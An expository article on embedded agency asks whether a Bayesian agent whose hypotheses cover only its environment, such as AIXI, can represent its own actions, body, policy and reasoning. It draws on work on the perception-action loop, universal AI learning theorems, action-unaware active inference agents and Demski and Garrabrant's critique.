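# Embedded agency: can a Bayesian agent with an external world model represent itself?

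## The perception-action loop and the Bayesian agent

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they model and act on. Animals, robots and running programs are all embedded agents, because they are made of the same matter as their surroundings and events in those surroundings can alter or destroy them. The standard mathematical theory of agents instead treats the agent as separate from its environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, receives sensor values from it, and assigns probabilities to its possible states.

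That agent is usually Bayesian. A Bayesian agent starts with a collection of hypotheses, gives each a probability (its prior), and revises the probabilities by a fixed rule as sensor values come in. In the standard theory, all of those hypotheses are about the environment, not the agent. Whether such an agent can still represent itself, and what would have to change if it can't, depends on details that informal descriptions tend to skip, mainly which variable influences which and what exactly the agent assigns probabilities to.

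### The loop as it really runs

The perception-action loop is the cycle in which an agent's action changes the environment and the environment returns a new sensor value. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) represents the loop as a Bayesian network, a diagram of random variables with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The paper is about active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, but the loop does not depend on that theory. Each time step $t$ has four variables: the state of the environment $e_t$, the sensor value $s_t$, the agent's memory state $m_t$ and its action $a_t$.

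The cycle starts with some environment state $e_0$, which produces a sensor value $s_0$. That value sets the first memory state $m_1$. Memory determines the action $a_1$, perhaps with some randomness, and the action together with $e_0$ determines the next environment state $e_1$. The new state produces $s_1$; then $s_1$, $a_1$ and $m_1$ jointly determine $m_2$, and so on up to a last step $T$. Since each variable depends only on the variables with arrows into it, the probability of a whole run is a product of small factors:

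$$p(e_{0:T}, s_{0:T}, a_{1:T}, m_{1:T}) = p(e_0)\,p(s_0\mid e_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(m_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},m_{t-1})\;p(a_t\mid m_t)\;p(e_t\mid a_t,e_{t-1})\;p(s_t\mid e_t)$$

Here $e_{0:T}$ abbreviates $e_0, e_1, \dots, e_T$. At $t=1$ there is no earlier action or memory, so the memory factor shrinks to $p(m_1\mid s_0)$.

The environment consists of the starting distribution $p(e_0)$, the environment dynamics $p(e_t\mid a_t,e_{t-1})$, and the sensor dynamics $p(s_t\mid e_t)$. The environment dynamics give the probability of each new state given the previous state and the action, and the sensor dynamics give the probability of each sensor reading given the current state. The remaining factors, the memory dynamics $p(m_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},m_{t-1})$ and the action generation $p(a_t\mid m_t)$, make up the agent.

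In Biehl and colleagues' formalism, a robot's motors and cameras are outside the agent. $a_t$ is the signal sent to the motor, and whatever the motor then does, including slipping and jamming, belongs to the environment dynamics. Likewise, $s_t$ is the signal that comes in from the camera, and the camera's noise belongs to the sensor dynamics. The agent is therefore a memory plus a rule for acting, and its body is part of the external world.

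For convenience, the agent's memory is assumed to keep everything. Each new memory state is the previous one with the latest sensor value and action appended, so $m_t$ is the history so far, and $p(a_t\mid m_t)$ becomes a policy, which gives the probability of each action after each history. The record of actions matters only if the policy is random, because an agent with a deterministic policy could recompute each past action from what it remembered at the time.

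Other people draw the network a little differently. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) compares several versions and finds that they differ mainly in how they describe the agent's internal dynamics. For example, some use one transition rule and others use two.

### What the agent has in mind

Everything so far concerns the generative process, the true dynamics that produce the sensor values. The agent usually has no access to them. What it has is a generative model: its own probability model of how hidden states and actions give rise to sensor values. Biehl and colleagues write $p$ for real probabilities and $q$ for the agent's, and put hats on the variables that the agent merely imagines. Collecting all the unknown parameters of the environment (how often the motor slips, say) into one symbol $\theta$, the model is

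$$q(\hat e_{0:T}, \hat s_{0:T}, \hat a_{1:T}, \theta) = q(\theta)\,q(\hat e_0\mid\theta)\,q(\hat s_0\mid \hat e_0,\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(\hat a_t)\;q(\hat e_t\mid \hat a_t,\hat e_{t-1},\theta)\;q(\hat s_t\mid \hat e_t,\theta)$$

The model has factors corresponding to the true process's environment dynamics and sensor dynamics, but none for its memory dynamics. It also has an unconditional $q(\hat a_t)$ where the true process has $p(a_t\mid m_t)$. In the model's Bayesian network, imagined actions therefore have no parents, because the arrow from memory to action is missing. Biehl and colleagues write that the agent "does not model its own decision process".

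The bare factor is useful, though, because the agent can set a parentless variable to any value without contradicting anything else in its model. For past steps, the agent sets $\hat a_t$ to the action it remembers taking. For future steps, it sets $\hat a_t$ to an action it is considering, works out the probable sensor values, and then does the same for another action.

The modelled sensor values and actions must range over the same sets as the real ones, so that the agent can plug in its data, but the modelled environment states can be anything. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) treats the process and the model as two systems that share an interface of actions and observations, and reviews a disagreement over how closely the model must copy the structure of the process. It proposes dropping the demand for a structural copy and comparing the two by whether they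 emit the same observations over time. A model can therefore be wrong about the environment and still predict well. The missing arrow is a different kind of omission, since $\hat a_t$ would still have no parents even if the agent included in $\hat e_t$ a detailed picture of a robot exactly like itself.

### Five assumptions

The loop and the model together rest on five assumptions. Biehl and colleagues state several outright, and the others are implicit in the factors.

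1. The sensor and action variables are fixed. The set of possible sensor values and the set of possible actions are finite, the same at every step, and known to the agent from the start. A robot that acquires a second arm halfway through needs a new loop.
2. The environment reaches memory only through the sensor. No factor for $m_t$ contains an environment state, so a magnet that wipes the robot's disk has no place in the product.
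3. The agent is always there for the next step. Every step up to $T$ has a memory state and an action, and the same rules produce them each time.
4. The agent does not model its policy. This one concerns the generative model, where $\hat a_t$ has no parents; in the true process the policy is there for anyone to see.
5. Inference costs nothing. Whatever computation lies between remembering and acting happens inside the single factor $p(a_t\mid m_t)$, and the environment stands still meanwhile.

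The last assumption is the most obviously false for any real machine. Biehl and colleagues note that perfect memory needs storage that grows only linearly with time, whereas exact updating involves a sum with $|\mathcal{E}|^t$ terms, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environment states and $t$ is the number of steps. With ten states and twenty steps, that is $10^{20}$ terms. They therefore introduce approximate methods, but the loop doesn't include the time an approximation takes either.

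A separated agent has beliefs only about its environment, not about its own policy. Authors also call such an agent "dualistic", "Cartesian" or "decoupled".

### Learning which environment it is in

Biehl and colleagues also show that if the modelled environment state is just the history so far, their agent makes the same predictions and belief updates as the Bayesian agents of general reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field with simpler notation. In that notation, an environment $\nu$ is a function that takes a history $h_{<t} = a_1 s_1 \dots a_{t-1}s_{t-1}$ and an action $a_t$ and returns a probability for each possible next percept $s_t$. A percept is the observation, and any reward, that the agent receives at one step. The agent's hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of environments $\nu$ to which it gives a positive prior probability $w(\nu)$.

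To predict, the agent averages over the class. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write the average, known as the Bayesian mixture, and the rule for revising the weights as follows:

$$\xi(s_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\nu(s_t\mid h_{<t},a_t),\qquad w(\nu\mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(s_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)}{\xi(s_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)}$$

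An environment gains weight whenever it gave the actual percept a higher probability than the average did.

Take a lamp and a button. At each step the agent either presses the button or leaves it alone, and then sees whether the lamp is on. It has two hypotheses, each with prior 1/2. Under "follow", the lamp is on exactly when the agent has just pressed. Under "random", the lamp is on half the time whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent presses, presses and leaves the button alone, and the lamp goes on, on, off: three matches. "Follow" gave these lamp readings probability 1, and "random" gave them $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$. So

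$$w(\text{follow}\mid h_{1:3}) = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18} = \frac{8}{9}$$

(After one match the figure was 2/3, after two 4/5.)

The choice of button has dropped out of this calculation, and it is worth seeing exactly where. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the probability of a history, when policy $\pi$ meets environment $\nu$, as a product of two separate pieces:

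$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{i\le t}\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\;\prod_{i\le t}\nu(s_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)$$

If the agent presses the button with probability 0.9 at each step, the policy piece for press, press, leave is $0.9\times0.9\times0.1=0.081$. This factor multiplies the probabilities under both "follow" and "random", so it cancels from their ratio. If the agent had left the button alone three times and the lamp had stayed off, the policy piece would have been 0.001, but the posterior probability of "follow" would still have been 8/9. Only the lamp's responses, then, are evidence about which hypothesis is true. Biehl and colleagues derive the same result from the missing arrow in their network.

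This is partly because the agent's hypotheses are environments. Leike and Hutter point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that an environment is "not a joint probability distribution on actions and percepts". It takes actions as given. So the agent can't formulate the hypothesis that a wiring fault both makes it press and lights the lamp, because its own pressing would then be evidence of the fault. Such a hypothesis has to predict actions and percepts together, and Meulemans and colleagues call hypotheses of this kind universes.

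Choosing is easy when actions are taken as given. Suppose the reward is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, and only the next step counts. Pressing has expected reward $\frac89\cdot1+\frac19\cdot\frac12=\frac{17}{18}$, and leaving the button alone has $\frac89\cdot0+\frac19\cdot\frac12=\frac1{18}$, so the agent presses. Both expected rewards are well defined even if the agent is certain to press, because each environment specifies a response to either input.

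### When the learning works

Suppose that the lamp in fact does the opposite of the button. The first reading contradicts "follow", so its weight falls to zero and "random" has all the weight from then on. Although its arithmetic is correct, the agent keeps expecting a coin toss from a perfectly predictable lamp, however many thousand times it presses the button, because the true hypothesis was not on its list.

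This cannot happen if the true process has positive prior probability, a condition called a grain of truth (or often "realizability" for a single agent in an environment). If $\mu$ is the true environment and $w(\mu)>0$, then the mixture gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, so its predictions cannot stay badly wrong for long. Meulemans and colleagues state the resulting theorem, which goes back to Blackwell and Dubins in 1962. With probability one, the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones in total variation, meaning that the largest gap between the two probabilities for any event in the whole future shrinks to zero. The environment may change over time in any way, provided that the changing environment is in the class.

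The prior also limits how much worse the agent predicts than someone who knew $\mu$ from the start. Its total extra loss is at most proportional to $\log(1/w(\mu))$. If the lamp does follow the button, the mixture gives $n$ matches in a row a probability of $\frac12+\frac12\cdot2^{-n}$. This is always above 1/2, so the agent loses less than one bit in total.

The theorem compares the mixture and the true environment under the same policy. It covers the future that the agent's own policy brings about, and does not guarantee accurate beliefs about what would have followed from actions the agent never tries.

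### AIXI

If the danger is leaving the truth off the list, an obvious remedy is a very long list. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, took that remedy close to its limit. He combined decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which a predictor averages over everything a computer program could produce, and the resulting agent is now known as AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole definition into a single line. It is easier to take in as two equations, one that weighs the candidate environments and one that plans:

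$$W(s_{1:m};\,a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\;U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,s_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\,\sum_{s_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{s_{k+1}}\cdots\,\max_{a_m}\sum_{s_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\,W(s_{1:m};\,a_{1:m}),\qquad\text{with } a \text{ in the place of } a_k \text{ on the right}$$

In the first equation, $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program $q$ is a candidate environment that takes the actions $a_{1:m}$ and prints the percepts $s_{1:m}$, where each $s_i$ consists of an observation and a reward $r_i$. The sum includes every program that prints exactly the percepts in question and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI learns only by dropping from the sum the programs whose output doesn't match its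 past percepts. Random environments need no separate treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

The second equation describes how AIXI plans. The bracket is the total reward from the present step $k$ to the final step $m$. The sums average over percepts, which AIXI can't control, and the maxima pick the best action at each later step given what AIXI would have seen by then. Sums and maxima alternate because percepts and actions do. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action with the highest expected total reward. Actions enter the equation as inputs to $q$ and as variables to maximise over, and no term gives them a probability.

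AIXI is the best policy against a mixture $\xi$ with the simplicity prior $w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is best in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments with these weights, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

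Some programs print a few percepts and then halt, or go on computing forever without printing another. The hypotheses in AIXI's class are therefore semimeasures, probability assignments whose total may be less than one. A semimeasure $\sigma$ satisfies $\sigma(h)\ge\sum_x\sigma(hx)$, where $hx$ is the sequence $h$ followed by the symbol $x$; for an ordinary probability distribution, the two sides are equal. If a program that runs the lamp has a one-in-ten chance of halting after the third step, "on" and "off" might each get probability 0.45 at the fourth step, and the missing 0.1 is the chance that there is no fourth reading.

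That is the literal interpretation of the shortfall. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers another, in which the shortfall is only a defect of the predictor, which has run out of predictions although the sequence continues. Deleting the defective programs is not a possible fix, because no procedure can identify them. Solomonoff's own prior has the same feature, since it gives positive probability to the observed string being finite, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The choice of interpretation bears on assumption 3, because a permanent end to percepts looks a lot like the end of the agent.

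A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates of its value that never decrease and that converge to the right answer. There may be no way to tell how far a given estimate is from that answer. The probability that a random program prints a particular output can be estimated this way, by running all programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints that output. AIXI's class $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all lower semicomputable environments, and the mixture $\xi$ is itself lower semicomputable.

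A function is limit computable if an algorithm can produce successive guesses that converge to its value, though the guesses may rise and fall before they converge. Leike and Hutter compare this to an "anytime algorithm", which can be interrupted at any moment for a provisional answer but never shows whether it has run long enough. They regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, and AIXI with an infinite horizon, as usually defined, does not meet it. (Hutter's 2012 overview had called AIXI's actions limit-computable for a finite lifetime.) One obstacle is that when two actions have exactly equal value, the guesses at their values may keep overtaking each other, and no finite computation can establish that they are equal. The other is that the usual definition of value conditions on surviving forever. Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by defining value recursively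 and accepting an agent within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, which is limit computable.

AIXI is therefore a more powerful kind of object than anything it has a hypothesis about. *From AGI to ASI* observes that AIXI is outside its own environment class, so it cannot consider itself part of the environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use AIXI as their model of a "dualistic" agent, one that exists outside its environment, and start their critique of the standard theory from this model.

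### Four meanings of "representing itself"

People who argue over whether a Bayesian agent can represent itself often have different achievements in mind. At least four are worth keeping apart.

Recording one's past actions is the least demanding form of self-representation. The agent of Biehl and colleagues does this by construction, since its memory contains every action it has taken. But such a record doesn't include a theory of what produced the actions. The lamp agent can know that it pressed the button twice and then left it alone without assigning any probability to pressing it next.

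An agent with beliefs about its own policy assigns probabilities to its own actions. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model that predicts observations from actions, a model that predicts actions from observations, and a model of the two together as they actually unfold. The three can have very different sizes. In their example, the environment hides a single bit. Action 0 replaces the bit with a fresh coin toss, action 1 leaves it unchanged, and the observation is a noisy copy of it. An agent that can leave the bit unchanged for any length of time can reach infinitely many different degrees of belief about it, so a full model of this environment needs infinitely many states. But if the actions are chosen by a controller with three memory states, which keeps the bit for one or two steps after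 each toss and then tosses again, a finite number of states is enough to predict the controller, and also to predict the controller and environment together. An agent can therefore know how the world would respond to anything it might do without knowing what it will do, and vice versa.

The standard agent can represent much of its body, because motors, wheels and cameras are part of the environment. Its hypothesis class may well include environments in which the left wheel slips. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its body parts, and nothing in the formalism prevents it from learning about either. The hardware that stores the memory and computes the policy is harder to represent. A hypothesis might describe a processor in the robot's chest in full detail, but in the agent's model the state of that processor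 can't determine $\hat a_t$, which has no parents. Events in the environment also can't overwrite $m_t$ in the loop, except through the sensor.

Modelling one's own reasoning is the most demanding kind of self-representation. It means representing the computation that produces the actions: the prior, the updating, and the search over plans. This differs from having beliefs about one's policy, since an agent can predict a habit without knowing what produces it, or know an algorithm but lack the time to compute its output. Assumption 5 rules out the second case, which is one reason the standard theory makes the two kinds of self-representation hard to tell apart. Hutter had this kind of self-modelling in mind when he suggested that self-awareness, in a technical sense, might need only that an agent have and use a model of itself, "including aspects of its own algorithm, and this recursively".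 He asked whether AIXI is self-aware in that sense and left the question open.

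## The case for keeping the agent outside its model

Someone can use the separated model without believing that agents are outside the physical world. Biehl and colleagues use the perception-action loop to describe a single physical system containing the agent, the environment and everything that passes between them. The agent is part of the product for $p$ and is missing only from $q$, its own model. A weather model likewise leaves out the computer it runs on, although that computer warms the air a little.

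On this view the line between agent and environment is a modelling choice, and the test of it is whether it does the job. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats even the model as partly the observer's: strictly, an observer interprets a system as having a model. (Who draws the boundary, and whether physics has already drawn it, is a dispute of its own.)

The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls the separation of agent from environment accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or a video game. It concedes that the separation is often false for real-world agents, because the environment computes them, but keeps it because decision theory for the alternative was underdeveloped in 2016. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a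 video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and doesn't suppose that the game is simulating him. A defender of the separation has to show that it is good enough for a robot too.

### The body as environment

An agent kept outside its model can still represent much of the robot it controls, because so little of the robot counts as the agent. The action is only the signal to the motor, so the robot can have hypotheses about everything after the signal.

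Suppose that a worn wheel slips half the time and a sound wheel slips a tenth of the time, and that the robot starts out treating its left wheel as equally likely to be worn or sound. It sends "forward" three times and senses a slip, a slip and a grip. This sequence has probability $0.5^3=0.125$ if the wheel is worn and $0.1\times0.1\times0.9=0.009$ if it is sound. The probability that the wheel is worn is now $0.125/0.134$, or about 93%. The robot has learned something about its own body through the same calculation as for the lamp and the button, without a special faculty of self-knowledge.

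Another reason Biehl and colleagues put the boundary at the signal is that the signals form a definite set, which the agent can use in its model. The physical effects of a noisy motor don't form such a set, and the robot never has full access to them anyway.

Hardware that the robot can observe works the same way. If a thermometer on the processor feeds one of the sensors, then "the processor overheats when the motors run hard" is an ordinary hypothesis about the environment. An environment may also respond to the whole history of actions, so the robot could learn from a suitable probe that a certain register in its chest reads 1 whenever it has just sent "left". It still can't represent the register as the source of the signal, but a robot that has learned that its commands stop working when the box in its chest gets hot has a reason to keep the box cool, whatever it takes the box to be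 for. (Whether it could also learn that a falling anvil would destroy the box, and the robot's percepts with it, is a much harder question.)

### Knowing what one has done

An efference copy is an internal record of a motor command that a nervous system can use to tell the effects of its own movements from other changes. In the loop of Biehl and colleagues, the arrow from action to memory plays this role, and they point out that many versions of the loop don't allow that arrow. Without it, an agent with a random policy has to infer its action from what it senses afterward.

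One tradition in motor control research, which includes the equilibrium-point hypothesis, holds that humans and other animals neither have nor need explicit access to their motor signals. Classical active inference follows that tradition. The actions taken belong only to the generative process, and the generative model instead has a hidden variable for the sequence of actions the agent is following. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents of this kind with agents that keep a copy of their actions.

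The paper calls a fixed sequence of actions a "policy", but here we call it a "plan", because we have so far used "policy" for a rule that responds to the history. An action-aware agent knows which actions it has taken, so the plans it considers differ only in their future actions. An action-unaware agent considers plans that run from the start of the episode to the end, and it has to infer which one it has been following before it can decide what to do next.

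At each step, an action-unaware agent does the following:

1. For every plan, it infers which states it would have passed through under that plan, and computes a free energy $\mathcal F$, which is high when the plan explains the observations badly.
2. It scores the rest of each plan by an expected free energy $\mathcal G$, which is high when the plan leads away from the preferred state and lower when the plan would teach the agent something about the maze.
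3. It gives each plan a probability proportional to $\exp(-\mathcal F-\mathcal G)$.
4. For each possible action, it adds up the probabilities of the plans that prescribe that action now, and takes the action with the largest total.

An action-aware agent does much the same, but it evaluates only one past in the first step. After each episode, both kinds of agent revise their estimates of what each action does in each place.

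The paper tests the agents in a T-shaped maze with the goal in the left arm, and in a three-by-three grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. The agents can see which tile they are on, and every move has a fixed effect, but they start with random guesses about those effects.

| | T-maze | 3×3 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Agents of each kind | 10 | 10 |
| Episodes | 100 | 180 |
| Actions per episode | 3 | 4 |
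| Possible plans | 64 | 256 |
| Optimal plans | 1 | 6 |
| All action-aware agents reach the goal | from episode 33, with some lapses | first in episode 37, then unsteadily |
| All action-unaware agents reach the goal | from episode 36, with slightly more mistakes | first in episode 38, then unsteadily |

In the T-maze, both kinds of agent found the best plan within the first 20 episodes. With ten agents of each kind, a lag of three episodes is too small to support a conclusion. In the grid, the two kinds performed similarly, but neither performed well. After every agent had succeeded, the success rate fell below 50% in some episodes, with the deepest drops among the action-unaware agents, then recovered and stayed mostly above 60%. Late in training, both kinds gave some inferior plans more probability than the optimal ones, and the paper leaves a fuller explanation to future work.

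The free energies are more direct evidence that the action-unaware agents had generally worked out what they did. At the last step in the T-maze, the plan with the lowest free energy was generally the one the agent had executed. When an agent strayed from its usual plan, free energy jumped for that plan and fell for the one it had followed. Both kinds of agent also reached nearly identical estimates of what each action does.

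An agent can therefore infer its past actions from their effects, as it does other hidden causes. This is easy in these mazes, because an agent that sees its tile and has learned where each move leads can usually work out its last move from its change of position. Noisy sensors or unreliable motors would make the test harder.

The inference also takes a lot of computation. With $n$ past states and $m$ plans, the work needed for perception grows with $n$ for an action-aware agent and with $nm$ for an action-unaware one. Four possible moves at each of ten steps give more than a million plans.

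Neither kind of agent has a model of the process that chooses its actions. In the generative model, the plan is a variable without parents, and a procedure outside the model computes the scores that set the plan's prior probabilities. The model also assumes that the agent follows one plan throughout an episode, whereas the agent pools all its plans afresh at every step. The action-unaware agents therefore learned the T-maze despite having a false account of where their actions came from, which a defender of separation can fairly count as a point in favour.

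### Why a planner wants its actions free

A planner has to compare actions that it will mostly never take, which parentless actions allow. Biehl and colleagues also show that the comparisons can share one stock of knowledge. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything the agent remembers, and let $\hat a_{t:T}$ be a sequence of future actions that it is considering. Its beliefs then split into two factors:

$$q(\hat s_{t:T},\hat e_{0:T},\theta\mid \hat a_{t:T},h_{<t})=q(\hat s_{t:T},\hat e_{t:T}\mid \hat a_{t:T},\hat e_{t-1},\theta)\;\,q(\hat e_{0:t-1},\theta\mid h_{<t})$$

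The second factor on the right contains what the agent has learned about the state of the environment so far and the parameters that govern it. The actions under consideration don't appear in this factor, so the agent can reuse it for every action sequence it compares. The agent uses the first factor to run the model forward from there.

The split would fail if the model included causes of the agent's actions. An action would then be evidence about its causes, just as the lamp is evidence about the wiring fault behind it, and a robot might decline to call for repairs because robots that call tend to be broken. Something like this happens in a variant of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter examine, whose beliefs cover actions and percepts jointly. When that agent considers an action, hypotheses that made the action likely gain weight. Whether an agent may assign probabilities to its own options is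 contested, but a separated agent can plan without settling the question.

### What the theorems guarantee

The best evidence for the separated model is a group of theorems about learning and reward. They concern the value of a policy, its expected future reward with later rewards discounted:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb E^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k$$

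The $\gamma_k$ are discount weights with a finite sum. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps values in the same range.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that, if the true environment $\mu$ is in the agent's hypothesis class, then for any policy $\pi$ whatever

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability one when $\pi$ acts in $\mu$. In other words, the agent learns how well its own policy will do. The proof is short. Because discounted reward lies between 0 and 1, two expectations of it can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions, and the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins sends that distance to zero.

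Besides the grain of truth, the theorem assumes finite sets of actions and percepts, bounded rewards and summable discounting. The environment doesn't have to repeat or allow recovery from mistakes. The policy doesn't have to belong to any class, or even be computable, because it contributes the same factor to both sides of $\xi^\pi(h)\ge w(\mu)\,\mu^\pi(h)$. AIXI can therefore learn about its environment even though its own policy is too complex to be among its hypotheses and it couldn't have predicted its own actions.

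Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint variant lacks this protection. Their test case is in effect the lamp that follows the button, where each percept copies the last action. The separated mixture gives the correct lamp readings at least some fixed positive probability, whatever the sequence of presses. The joint mixture's probability for the correct readings shrinks to zero on at least one sequence. That sequence is uncomputable and chosen to cause this failure, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce one like it, so the result doesn't prove that the joint agent fails in practice. They also find that rescaling the joint mixture into a proper probability distribution restores learning in deterministic environments.

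The guarantee's value depends on the grain-of-truth assumption. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defends this assumption by arguing that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a finite volume with finite energy holds finite information. The class of all computable environments should then include the real one. This defence is reasonable for a robot among ordinary objects, but it doesn't extend to an environment that contains a machine as powerful as AIXI, because AIXI isn't computable.

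The value theorem, like the prediction theorem, does not cover actions the agent never tries, so a policy whose value the agent knows exactly may still be poor. The optimality theorems only partly address this gap.

Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the policy that is best for the mixture is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the class and better in at least one. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, so a rival that did better in one and no worse in the others would have a higher average. This is impossible because the mixture-optimal policy has the highest average. A refinement limits how much a rival can gain in one environment by doing worse in another. If two environments have weights 0.9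 and 0.1, a rival that loses 0.01 in the first can gain at most 0.09 in the second. Hutter regards Pareto-optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but it is a weak condition on its own.

His other theorem gives a condition under which an agent becomes as good as one that knew the true environment from the start. A policy is self-optimizing if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class. If any self-optimizing policy exists for the class, the mixture-optimal policy is self-optimizing too.

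Some classes of environments have no such policy. Suppose the first press of one of two buttons permanently determines whether the lamp works. In one environment, the left button keeps the lamp working and the right button breaks it. In the other, the effects are reversed, so no policy can do well in both.

Hutter's positive example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next observation depends only on the present observation and action, and some policy visits every state again and again. An agent with $m$ steps to live can act at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of them, estimate how the environment works, and then follow the best policy under that estimate. The average losses from exploration and from estimation errors both shrink like $m^{-1/3}$. In a lifetime of a million steps, the agent explores for about ten thousand steps and has an average loss of roughly 0.01, up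 to a constant. The mixture-optimal policy achieves the same rate if the class is finite. With discounting, the agent has to become more farsighted as it ages. Weights of $1/k^2$ satisfy the theorem, but the usual geometric weights don't.

Meulemans and colleagues, who develop an embedded alternative, list Pareto-optimality and self-optimization among the "nice properties" of the separated agent. But Bayes-optimal agents often explore too little outside favourable classes of environments. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) offers a remedy that also needs no self-model. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and draws again. In any countable class that contains the true environment, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value still attainable shrinks to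 zero. If the agent has already broken the lamp, the best value still attainable is low. The paper's bound on the agent's lifetime loss requires the further assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

All these results average over histories in which $\pi$ supplies every action. They describe a policy that is, in Wyeth and Hutter's words, "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". They do not cover a robot whose surroundings could rewrite its program.

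### Which kinds of self-representation this delivers

With the separated model, the agent has a record of its past actions and can model its body, including any hardware its sensors can reach. The simulations suggest that the agent can sometimes reconstruct its actions from their effects, without the record.

It doesn't provide beliefs about the agent's own policy, although the action-unaware agents come close, because they assign probabilities to plans that include moves they haven't made yet. But those probabilities depend partly on how good each plan looks, and the agent acts on them, so they are closer to a decision in progress than to a prediction learned from its own behavior. Nothing in $q$ represents the agent's reasoning.

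## The objection from embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of agents that are part of the world. They informally survey obstacles to such a theory but do not provide one, and they introduce the survey with two characters, Alexei and Emmy.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of presses would produce. He never has to think about himself. He might press a button to see what happens, but the result only helps him rule out games and doesn't change how he thinks.

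Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no function to feed inputs into, only an environment that contains her, and the action she chooses is one more fact about that environment. Since she takes only one action, it isn't obvious what it means for that action to be better than the others. (The five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that reasons about its own program can end up taking the smaller of two banknotes, comes from this difficulty.)

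AIXI is the formal version of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant contrast it with Emmy, but they also admire it because it makes them feel they understand how Alexei works. They would like to understand Emmy equally well.

### Four marks of an embedded agent

Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these differences are connected. For example, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear what counts as her output. Still, each difference conflicts with a separate part of the perception-action loop.

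The lack of well-defined channels is an objection to assumption 1, that the agent has a fixed and known set of possible sensor values and actions. Suppose two robots run the same program with the same memories, in identical rooms with a button each. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one robot should act as if its decision controls both. Its action is one button press or two, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. A defender of the loop can reply that a particular wire runs from each robot to its own button, and that the other robot is part of the environment. That is a fair answer about the physics, but it doesn't settle how much the robot should regard as the result of its choice.

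Emmy's small size is a reason to doubt both assumption 5, that inference uses no computing resources, and the grain of truth, which the learning theorems require but the loop doesn't. Emmy can't store even one world model that is accurate in every detail, so Demski and Garrabrant conclude that some of her updates won't fit the Bayesian framework. They allow that a small agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its world but be able to work out the consequences only roughly.

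Assumption 4, that the agent does not model its policy, conflicts with Emmy's ability to reason about herself, especially about her future. Someone visiting a new city plans the drive there but not every step on foot, and trusts her later self with the rest. Demski and Garrabrant call this Vingean reflection: trusting a future self to pursue one's goals intelligently without being able to predict exactly what it will do. A standard Bayesian agent can't do this, because it knows all the consequences of its beliefs. If it knows which optimal policy its future self will follow, it can work out what that self will do. Self-improvement also conflicts with assumption 3, because the loop applies the same rules for memory and action at every step. Those rules can respond to experience, but the agent can't replace them.

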